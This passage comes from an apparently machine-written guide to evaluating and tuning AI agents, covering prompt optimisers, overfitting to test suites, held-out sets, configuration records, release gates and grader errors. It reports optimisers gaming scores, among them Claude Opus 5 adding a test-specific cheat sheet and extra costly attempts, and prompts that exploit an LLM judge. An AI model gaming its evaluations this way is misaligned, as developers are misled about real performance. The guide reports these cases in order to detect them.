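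GEPA also needs far fewer runs than reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself and learns only from numerical scores. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average test score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 runs per benchmark, while reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000. GEPA used most of its runs for validation, to choose between prompts rather than to write new ones.

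### Optimisers that edit the whole harness

Some optimisers also rewrite the rest of the agent harness, such as its tools and control loop. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to improve simple agents on four benchmarks. The optimising model could change the agent's code, but not the language model inside the agent, the tasks or the grader. It had access to transcripts and individual results for a set of development tasks, but received only the total score for the validation tasks. It had no access to the test tasks, which the researchers ran after it submitted a final version.

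The best optimiser was Claude Opus 5. In one set-up, it raised the test score of an agent that answers questions about company documents from 34% to about 78% on average. On two of the benchmarks, the optimisers also started from harnesses of different quality. They closed an average of 31% of the gap to a perfect score when the starting harness did not work at all, but only about 2% when they started with the strongest one.

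An optimiser that can edit code can also raise the score in ways a developer may not want. In one run on the company documents, Claude Opus 5 added a cheat sheet for tables in the collection, then increased the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to six. The cheat sheet is of little use for other documents, and the extra attempts cost money every time someone asks a question.

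### Three ways to gain without improving

A tuned agent may score higher because it has become better at its job. Its score can also rise for three other reasons.

The winning version may have had *lucky runs*. It may also *fit the suite's peculiarities*. For example, if every large refund in the shop's tests is for $140, a prompt that tells the agent to hand off refunds of $140 or more will pass them all. With that prompt, the agent will pay a real customer a $120 refund against the policy. Or the version may *exploit the grader*, as when more confident closing messages lead an LLM judge to accept failed refunds.

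Developers can tell these causes apart by testing the winning version again under different conditions.

| Cause of the gain | Same tasks, new runs | New tasks, same grader | New tasks, careful human grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky runs | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| The suite's peculiarities | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Exploiting the grader | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
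| Real improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A real gain may be a mixture of all four, in which case it shrinks from one column to the next.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

Luck alone can produce a large gain. Suppose the shop's developers write 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%. They score each prompt once, on its own random draw of 50 tasks. The standard deviation of one score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 normally distributed values lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so:

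average excess of the best score = 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 13 points

The winning prompt will score about 73%, and the developers will think they have found a much better one. The excess depends on the number of prompts and the number of tasks.

| Tasks per score | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8 points | 13 points | 17 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 6 points | 9 points |
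| 800 | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |

Trying five times as many prompts adds only a few points. Halving the excess takes four times as many tasks.

The manual loop has the same problem, even though the developers compare only two prompts at a time. If they keep a new prompt only when it beats the best score on record, after 20 equally good prompts the record is the best of 20 scores. A lucky record also leads them to reject real improvements. If the record is 72%, a prompt with a true success rate of 65% will beat it only about 12% of the time. Rerunning the current prompt alongside each new one makes that comparison fair.

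The calculation so far assumed that each prompt was tested on its own sample of tasks. Developers normally reuse the same 50 tasks, so a hard task lowers every prompt's score equally, and equally good prompts differ in score only because of variation between runs. In the earlier example with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, that variation made up 40% of the total. The average excess is then 1.87 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 8 points instead of 13. If each task either always passed or always failed, all 20 prompts would tie and there would be no excess.

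Running the winner again on the same 50 tasks removes the 8 points of luck on average, but it leaves another error in place. The tasks may be easier or harder than the shop's real work, and this moves all 20 scores together, typically by about 5 points in either direction. The developers can discover this error only by testing on other tasks.

The 8-point figure also assumes that all the prompts have the same chance of success on any given task. Real prompts with equal overall success rates have different strengths. One might be better with impostors, and another with customers who want two things at once. If the suite contains many impostors, the first will win, and will win again in a rerun. A fixed suite therefore reduces the effect of luck, but its particular mix of tasks influences which prompt is chosen.

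### Learning the suite

The crudest way to fit a prompt to a test suite is to include the suite's answers in it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials on nine benchmarks. One of the agents run on τ-bench's airline tasks had worked examples in its prompt, and the examples included tasks from the test itself. The researchers found this when they used a language model to search the transcripts, after they had paid for the runs, and they withdrew the agent's results. No optimiser was involved, and the agent's design came from the benchmark's own makers, so researchers who checked only their own edits would have missed the leak.

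Tuning prompts against a suite that tests only one side of a behaviour leads the agent to overdo that behaviour. At the shop, an optimiser given only valid refund requests could reach a perfect score with a prompt that tells the agent to refund everyone. Holding back some of those requests for a final test would not reveal the problem, because they would all be valid too. Anthropic's web-search tests covered both sides, but finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

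Small details of wording can also have a large effect on a score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to search for instructions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the score fell much further than the model's mathematical ability. A search for higher scores can also find such details.

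Fitting a prompt to particular tasks does no harm if the prompt will only be used on those tasks. Agrawal and colleagues did this deliberately when they used GEPA to write fast programs for particular computer chips, putting the same problems in both the feedback set and the validation set. The shop can't do the same because its future customers will bring different problems.

### How much of a gain survives on new tasks

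Lumer, Sen and colleagues measured the loss directly in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026). They used GEPA to tune an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The score ran from 0 to 1 and depended mostly on whether the cited pages supported the claims, but a wrong answer scored 0. GEPA used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for validation, and the researchers held out 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither set.

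The best of GEPA's six new versions raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the 500 held-out tasks, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new version was better, but its gain on the held-out tasks was less than half the gain measured on the validation tasks. The researchers repeated the whole optimisation twice.

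| Optimisation | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Memorisation seems unlikely to be the explanation, even though nearly half of the winning text consisted of training questions with their answers. The new version gained only 0.090 on those exact questions, about the same as on new topics. The copied answers could hardly have raised the validation score either, since the validation questions covered other topics.

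Lumer and colleagues instead blame selection on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge. Their figures fit that explanation. The effect size they report implies that the change in score varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. In the first optimisation, the two gains differed by 0.123, a little under two standard errors. Choosing the best of several versions would push the validation score up further.

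Ursekar and colleagues found a similar pattern with harness optimisers in August. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score available to the optimiser. Without bias, about half (81) would have done so. But all the runs on each benchmark shared the same validation and test tasks, and a slightly harder test set would produce the same pattern. They therefore conclude only that the best validation score is too optimistic. When they ran the finished harnesses with other language models, every harness lost part of its gain on three of the four benchmarks, so some of the edits had suited the original model in particular.

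In November, *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) reported no systematic evidence of overfitting, although its optimiser has no validation set. The optimiser works much like the manual loop. An agent runs all the training tasks, examines up to 15 of the worst results, groups the errors, edits the prompt and reruns all the tasks. It normally reverts an edit that lowers the score. After five or six rounds, the optimiser returns the prompt with the best training score. The agent's instructions discourage it from copying questions or answers into the prompt. The resulting prompts mostly matched or beat GEPA's on the held-out tasks of six public benchmarks.

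In some of their tests on business tasks, however, the optimised prompt scored lower than the original. GEPA's prompt for answering questions about products scored 73.3% on held-out tasks, compared with 83.7% for the original prompt. GEPA had used one set of tasks for both feedback and validation in that test. The researchers' own optimiser lowered a customer-support agent's score from 79.8% to 76.3% when the agent ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, although the confidence intervals overlap. Both optimisers could have returned the original prompt, but each returned a different one because it had scored at least as well on the tasks used for selection.

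### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once two questions are separated: whether the tuned agent is better than the original on new tasks, and whether its score during tuning was accurate. Lumer and colleagues found that the tuned agent was better but that its score during tuning was inaccurate. Dumitrescu and colleagues mainly compared different optimisers on held-out tasks. Good results there show that the prompts improved, but scores during tuning could still have exaggerated the improvement.

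The number of tasks probably matters too. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, Dumitrescu and colleagues used about 150 training tasks, judging by their run counts. Five rounds of editing leave six prompts to choose from, including the original. If all six had a true success rate of 60% and each was scored on its own random sample of tasks, the best score would on average be about 5 points too high with 150 tasks per prompt and about 13 points too high with 24. Several of the public benchmarks also have definite answers, whereas Lumer and colleagues used LLM judges to assess citations.

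The amount of detail in an optimiser's feedback may also affect its results. Lumer and colleagues replaced GEPA's notes on each kind of citation fault with a single overall score. The average change on held-out tasks fell from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, although they ran each version only twice. Dumitrescu and colleagues had a similar result with an agent that schedules meetings. Their optimiser raised the original prompt's score from 51.4% to 71.1% when it had individual results and transcripts, but lowered it to 36.1% when it had only the total. An optimiser given details of why a refund failed can fix the cause. With only a total, it has to guess at edits and is more likely to keep one that raised the score by chance.

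No experiment has varied all of these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Keeping some tasks back

The standard remedy is a *held-out set*, a group of tasks that neither the developers nor the optimiser uses for tuning. The shop could split its tasks into three groups. The optimiser would get full transcripts for the first group and only the total score for the second, which it would use to choose between prompts. The third group would be the held-out set, and the developers would run it once, on the chosen prompt and the original.

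Tests in different groups must differ in substance. If the first group has a kettle refund and the third has a toaster refund with the same details, a prompt that has learned the first group will also score well on the third. Lumer and colleagues avoided this by putting all the questions about one article in the same group.

A held-out set needs enough tasks to give a useful estimate. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If the shop has only 50 tasks, splitting them leaves too few in each part to be useful. Dumitrescu and colleagues give this as a reason to tune and select on the same tasks when labelled examples are scarce. The developers can still test the result on new tasks later. A held-out set also has the same faults as the tasks it was drawn from. If the original tasks are all valid refunds, or the grader accepts false reports,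 the held-out score will be wrong in the same way as the score on the tuning tasks.

Fresh tasks avoid some of these problems. The shop could write new ones each month from recent support conversations, which would also cover new products and complaints. It should run both the old and new prompts on these tasks, because one month's tasks may be harder than the last. In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, for example, the original prompts scored 0.672 on the validation tasks and 0.702 on the held-out ones. The main drawback is that someone has to write and check the new tasks.

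Developers can also look at the score less often, or reveal less of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, let an agent run the whole search but showed it only the average accuracy on the validation tasks. The agent then chose or wrote a final prompt based on everything it had tried, and didn't have to pick the one with the top validation score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original prompt scored 35.6% on the test tasks, GEPA's scored 42.2% and this agent's scored 53.3%. The two optimisers differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the final choice contributed. If developers try fewer prompts, they may also stop before they find a good one.

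Running the best few prompts again and choosing among them by the new scores alone removes much of the luck from the choice. Grading the same runs again is less useful because it reduces the judge's inconsistency but not the agent's own variation between runs. When Lumer and colleagues had the judges score each run three times, the gain on held-out tasks did not increase.

Someone should also read the winning prompt before the shop uses it. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers from theirs and left only the general rules, such as citing one source for each claim. The shorter version kept about 57% of the gain on 100 held-out tasks, and the difference between the two versions was small enough to be chance. The full version also increased the agent's token use by about a third.

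### A held-out set that developers can reuse

A held-out set stops being independent once its results influence the next edit. If the shop tests a prompt on its held-out tasks and changes the prompt because of the score, those tasks have become part of the tuning, even if nobody has read the transcripts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much reusing a held-out set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes and assigned every label by chance, so no method could predict new labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets.

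Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each new version, the program:

1. compares the training score with the held-out score;
2. returns only the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus a little random noise;
3. otherwise returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

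When the training and held-out scores agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data and so can't fit a model to it. When they disagree, the noise hides the exact held-out score. In the random-data experiment, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the checks reveal overfitting.

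The proof requires far more data than an agent's developers have. To check 20 prompts to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the shop would need more than four million held-out tasks under the paper's formula. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser ones but still had 10,000 held-out examples. With 50 tasks, the two scores would often differ by more than 4 points by chance alone, and false alarms would soon use up the budget.

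*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method in which scientists develop hypotheses on one set of data and use a second set only to confirm them before publication. The shop can do the same without the mathematics by tuning its prompts on one set of tasks and running the held-out set only before a release. It can then write replacements for any held-out tasks whose results led to another edit.

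## Keeping versions of the agent, the tests and the graders

A test before a release compares two versions of an agent, so developers need to know exactly what each version contained and how they tested it. If the refund agent's pass rate falls from 85% to 79%, the cause may be the new prompt, a model update from the supplier that week, or a grader that a colleague made stricter. Without a record of every part, the shop can't tell which change lowered the pass rate, and it may not be able to restore the version that worked.

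### What a configuration record contains

A configuration record lists everything that could have affected a test result. The table shows one for version 42 of the refund agent, with invented values.

| Part | Entry | What the shop can't find out without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Name requested, and the dated snapshot that ran | Whether the supplier changed the model between tests |
| Prompts | Revision 42 | Which wording led the agent to skip an identity check |
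| Tool descriptions | Revision 9 | Whether the agent knew that `process_refund` takes dollars, not cents |
| Agent harness | Code version `7c1e` | Whether the model or the software repeated a failed refund |
| Retrieval data | Help articles as of 1 November | Which returns policy the agent read |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each trial | Whether the agent remembered Maria Lind from an earlier trial |
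| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, no fixed seed | Whether new settings made the results more variable |
| Budgets | 30 actions, 5 minutes | Whether a failed agent had less time than its predecessor |
| Environment image | Hash `91ab` | Whether a package update broke a tool |
| Task set | 400 tasks, revision 17 | Whether the score rose because somebody removed hard tasks |
| Graders | Code checks, revision 12; judge's model snapshot and rubric, revision 5 | Whether the agent improved or the grading became more lenient |
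| Run | 20 November, one trial per task | Whether a fault at the supplier that day affected the score |

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) separates the identity of each part from its revisions. The refund prompt remains the same item for as long as the shop uses it, but each revision is fixed, so editing revision 42 creates revision 43. A release is a list of these fixed revisions, which the shop can compare with another list or run again.

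The record should include both what the developers asked for and what ran. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) calls these the requested and the resolved configuration. For example, a developer who requests version 2.0 or later of a package may get 2.3 in October and 2.4 in November. The request is the same both times, so only the resolved version shows the difference.

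Model names and container labels can hide changes in the same way. A supplier can direct an old model name to a new model, and a benchmark's maintainers can put a new container under an old label. For files, a hash reveals such changes because it is a short code calculated from the contents, and changing the contents changes the code. The shop can't hash a model it reaches only over the internet, but if it records the date of the run, it can at least check the supplier's announcements.

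### What benchmark papers leave out

Published results often lack these details. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different agent harnesses, and the official harness's label had since moved to a different version. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still didn't know which score to cite.

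They then checked eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static tests, such as sets of exam questions. For each item, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| What the paper should disclose | Agent benchmarks | Static tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent harness and environment | 0.44 | – |
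| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a hash for its environment. The researchers found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend that evaluation harnesses write the record automatically. They added this to two open-source harnesses with about 30 lines of code each.

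The averages are rough because one person scored all the papers, once, and had only the abstract and the code repository's documentation for two of them. The cost scores also look inconsistent. A static test called MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got none for reporting the same thing. Without the cost item, agent papers would still disclose less, averaging 0.47 against 0.71. A low score means that readers can't tell exactly what the researchers ran, even if the experiment was good.

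### Comparing a new version with the old one

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed regression suite whenever developers change the model, the prompts, the method for ranking search results or a large part of the document collection. For a larger comparison before a release, the shop could:

1. write down its release rule before anyone sees a score;
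2. run the current version and the new one on the same tasks in the same week, with the same environment and graders;
3. confirm that every trial received a grade, and count infrastructure faults separately;
4. compare the versions task by task, and read the transcripts where only one of them passed;
5. apply the rule, and release the new version, investigate it or reject it;
6. keep the old configuration ready, and roll back to it if the new version causes trouble after release.

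The current version needs a new run because its old score may come from a different model with the same name or from an earlier set of tasks.

Suppose the shop is willing to risk a loss of up to 3 percentage points, perhaps because the new version is cheaper. It counts the tasks that only the new version passed (fixed) and those that only the old version passed (broken). With n tasks and one trial of each, the change in the pass rate and its 95% margin of error are:

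change = (fixed − broken) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / n) / n

The shop releases the new version if the whole interval is above −3 points, rejects it if the whole interval is below −3, and investigates otherwise. It also rejects any version that issues a refund without an identity check. The table applies this rule to four possible changes, each tested on 400 tasks, and compares it with a threshold that accepts any version scoring at least 80%.

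| Score before and after | Fixed | Broken | 95% interval for the change | 80% threshold | Paired rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% to 78% | 26 | 14 | −0.1 to +6.1 points | Block | Release |
| 89% to 82% | 10 | 38 | −10.3 to −3.7 points | Release | Reject |
| 81% to 80% | 18 | 22 | −4.1 to +2.1 points | Release | Investigate |
| 82% to 86.5%, with one unverified refund | 30 | 12 | +1.4 to +7.6 points | Release | Reject |

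The threshold blocks the first change, which probably improved the agent, and allows the second, which broke 38 tasks. Because it doesn't depend on the old version's score, a good agent can lose several points before the threshold blocks a release, and improvements to a weak agent can't be released until it reaches 80%.

Chance makes this worse on small suites. If every task in a 50-task suite is equally difficult, an agent with a true success rate of 85% will score below 80% about 12% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 75% will score 80% or higher about 26% of the time.

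Thresholds are popular because they are easy to set up. Secchi (2026), in *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI*, adds one to a Google Cloud project with a single setting, which blocks any code change that brings the average score below 4 out of 5. Google's documentation gives a default threshold of 0.8. A threshold will catch an agent that has stopped working, but an average can hide a serious failure. If 49 conversations score 5 and the one with an impostor scores 1, the average is 4.92.

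### Investigating an unclear result

In the third row of the table, the new version may be slightly better or more than 3 points worse. The shop can run more tasks, as the earlier sample-size calculations suggest, and look for a pattern in the 22 broken ones. If most involve customers who want two refunds at once, the developers can work on how the agent handles those requests.

*AgentAssay* (2026) also has a verdict of "inconclusive". It fails a version only if the decline is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and passes a version only if the test had enough trials to detect such a decline. But a version with a small, statistically significant decline can neither pass nor fail. More trials won't change that, because they only make the small decline more certain. The shop's rule avoids this problem by comparing the whole interval with the acceptable loss.

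*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from company documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version is more than 3 points worse than the old one. By default, it blocks the version if that probability is 80% or more, sends it to a person for review if it is between 50% and 80%, and otherwise allows the release. It can release a version with a 49% chance of being more than 3 points worse. In simulations, one configuration of the gate released between 22.2% and 35.1% of the versions that had got worse, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive gate. That is a modest improvement, and a team that wants more protection will have to run more tests or accept more manual reviews.

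Developers can test the gate by deliberately damaging the agent. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed safety rules from the prompts of two systems that handle support tickets. The share of tickets handled according to policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered the policy score by only 2 points. In a set of 60 tickets, 2 points is about one ticket, so a gate this sensitive may often block harmless changes.

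Showing that a gate works on real releases is harder. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 evaluations over four weeks, in which the gate approved 36 and marked two for rollback because too few answers had supporting evidence. No approved version failed a later evaluation, but those evaluations used the same criteria, so they can't reveal faults the gate doesn't measure.

After fixing a failure, developers can add a test for it to the suite. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends never removing these regression cases and running each one three to five times. Never removing them is too strict if the policy changes. If the shop raises its refund limit to $150, the task that expects the agent not to approve a $140 refund becomes wrong, and the shop should replace it. Whenever a task is added or replaced, the suite gets a new revision number, and scores from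 the old revision are no longer directly comparable with new ones.

### When the judge is the same but its errors change

An LLM judge's error rates can change between versions of an agent, as in the earlier refund example. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measures how often this affects a choice between versions. The study covers 20 pairs of coding-agent configurations, such as an older and a newer model in the same harness, on 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. Three judges graded the patches, which gave 60 comparisons, and Li checked their verdicts against the benchmark's unit tests.

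In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, a developer relying on the judge would have concluded that the new version was better, although the unit tests couldn't establish an improvement. The judges were also more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent.

On τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's score ignores. The penalty may have been justified, since that score can miss broken rules. The shop should decide whether such habits matter before it compares versions.

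As in Fiedler's exam-question experiment, correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version made the comparison less accurate. The typical error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current work on the same tasks. With 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, so the judge saved little labelling.

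### Trials that nobody graded

A missing grade can look exactly like a failure. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results from two public leaderboards using their published files, without running any agents. The leaderboards were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), by Kapoor and colleagues, and the one for τ²-bench.

HAL ran τ-bench's airline tasks with Tool-Calling, a harness written for the benchmark, and with Generalist, a general-purpose one. Liu compared the two on nine models and the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist's published success rate was 0.30, 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose harness makes an agent less accurate.

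But τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a person, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and shut down without waiting for the reply, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a zero. Tool-Calling received a grade in 98% of its trials and Generalist in only 51%.

Liu replayed the agents' actions from the ungraded trials and applied the benchmark's scoring rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. It still trailed Tool-Calling on seven of the nine models, down from eight, but many of the remaining differences were too small to detect reliably with that number of trials.

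Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change, which even an idle agent passes, so the corrected rate of 0.43 is not a clean measure of ability. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passed trials on those tasks, so HAL had wrongly recorded them as failures. The comparison now applies the same rule to both harnesses.

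### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

HAL's costs were wrong too. Its logging software could record one model call twice, once in an outer layer and again in an inner layer. HAL added up both records, which exactly doubled the token count in 70 of the 134 runs that had logs, while 46 runs had no double counting. HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it had cost $74.99. Because only some runs were double-counted, the leaderboard could make one agent look more expensive than another when it wasn't.

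Many transcripts also wrongly listed the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader calculates the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

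At the shop, this error could put a correct `process_refund` call in the transcript of an agent that never tried to issue a refund. A developer reading the transcript would look for a fault in the payment service, and an LLM judge might conclude that the agent had completed the task. Deleting the last few actions wouldn't always remove the grader's actions, because the harness sometimes added the agent's closing message after them.

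### Grading old transcripts again

When developers improve a grader, they can apply it to saved transcripts without paying for new runs, as long as the transcripts contain everything the new grader needs. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* also recommends recording the rubric version with every score, because regrading can give the same transcript several scores.

τ²-bench offers a command for grading old files again. Liu tried it with several versions of the grading software and found three different results.

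| Tasks | What changed | Effect on scores | Warning to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | Corrections to the grader | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth | The maintainers announced that old and new scores weren't comparable |
| Airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Between −7 and +2.5 points | The maintainers listed the changes but gave no such warning |
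| Telecom | The software misread four old files | Between −59 and −82 points | The software warned about individual calls but still printed a score |

The banking changes were correct, and Liu found no trial that had gone from a pass to a fail. The changes still reordered the leaderboard, because some agents had lost more points than others to the old grader's mistakes. In the airline test, the verdict changed on 77 of 800 trials, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

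The telecom scores changed because of a naming mismatch, not because of the agents. In some of these tests, the agent works alone and operates the customer's phone itself. The software recognises files from such tests by the agent's name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those files, the software rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, so every replayed action on the phone failed. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, while a companion file with the expected name kept its original score.

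### The maintainers' response and Liu's checks

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then HAL had used notices on its pages to describe the double counting, call Generalist's airline scores a lower bound and explain how to remove the grader's actions. The stored results remained unchanged, so downloaded copies still had the errors. As of 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to the reports about their software. An outside contributor had proposed a fix for the misread telecom files, but it was still waiting for approval.

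Liu proposes five checks:

- report the share of trials that received a grade;
- count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the total of all log entries and the total without duplicates;
- label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's;
- name the version of the grader and tasks behind each score, publish the changes when grading old transcripts again, and stop if too many replayed tool calls return something different;
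- store a list of known errors with the data, where people who download it will find it.

These checks mostly use information that the software already has. If the score had been reported as "0.30, with 51% graded", readers would have seen at once that nearly half the grades were missing. Zeloni and colleagues go further and give missing evidence its own verdict, "not evaluable", so that it can never count as a pass.

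Audits can also contain errors. In the first report, Liu missed 73 graded Generalist trials by checking for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and published a correction in November. The study covers only two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but many other agent tests combine graders, logging software and old files in similar ways.

### A proposed common format

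Developers often write tests for one agent framework and can't easily use them with another. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common interface. An agent that supports ECP accepts commands to start, advance by one turn and reset before the next test. After each turn, it returns its reply to the user, its tool calls and an explanation that evaluators can check. A separate file, the manifest, lists the tests and their rules. If any check fails, the software can block the code change that caused it.

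The proposal includes working software for four existing agent frameworks. ECP currently records the name and arguments of each tool call, but not what the tool returned. In the run with the expired card, it would record the call to `process_refund` and the message announcing the refund, but not the error between them. ECP's built-in graders check text, tool use and LLM judges' verdicts, so the shop would still need its own check on the refunds table.

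ECP's reports are also easy to alter. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add a digital signature and hashes of the manifest, the agent's version and the model identifiers, so that outsiders can verify which configuration produced a result. They also want the software to reject an LLM judge whose calibration is missing or out of date. They haven't yet shown that ECP finds more faults than checking final results alone, or that independently written implementations work together.

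### Damage that Anthropic's tests missed

Even a company with extensive tests can release a change that makes its product worse. Anthropic has described six such changes in two post-mortems. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to Anthropic's coding agent in March and April 2026.

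| Change | What went wrong | Why the tests didn't prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing, August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | It affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first |
| Server settings, August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies | The fault was occasional, and the release tests didn't look for unexpected characters |
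| Token selection, August 2025 | The software sometimes lost the most probable next token | A compiler fault appeared only under certain conditions |
| Default effort, March 2026 | Claude Code spent less time reasoning | The tests found slightly lower quality, but Anthropic accepted it in return for speed |
| Clearing old reasoning, March 2026 | Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps | The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour |
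| Shorter replies, April 2026 | A prompt limiting the length of replies harmed coding | The original set of tests found no decline |

In 2025, results could get worse while the model and the customers' prompts stayed exactly the same. A customer's configuration record would have shown no change except the date. An average score can also hide a problem like the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the success rate falls by less than a point, which is too small a change for most test suites to detect. But a later change to how Anthropic distributed requests raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

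Anthropic had also released changes to small groups first, but this didn't catch the faults. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the damage didn't show up in the test results. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

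The 2026 change to Claude's old reasoning got through code reviews by people and software, unit tests, full tests of the product and use by employees. Claude Code was supposed to delete the reasoning once, when a user returned after at least an hour, but it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A test suite that starts every trial in a fresh session would not trigger this fault. At the shop, the equivalent test would have Lind leave halfway through the conversation and return an hour later.

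The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after releasing it. The post-mortem gives no margin of error, and some drops will appear by chance in a broad set of evaluations, though chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

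The change to the default effort was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had detected the drop in answer quality. Anthropic thought users would accept slightly worse answers in return for shorter waits, and many disagreed. A release rule can set the acceptable drop in advance, but the people who write it can still choose the wrong figure.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more employees use exactly the same version as customers. It will give changes that might reduce quality a longer trial period, then release them gradually. The shop could similarly give a new refund agent to 5% of its customers first, as long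 as it records which version handled each conversation.

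## From test scores to performance in real use

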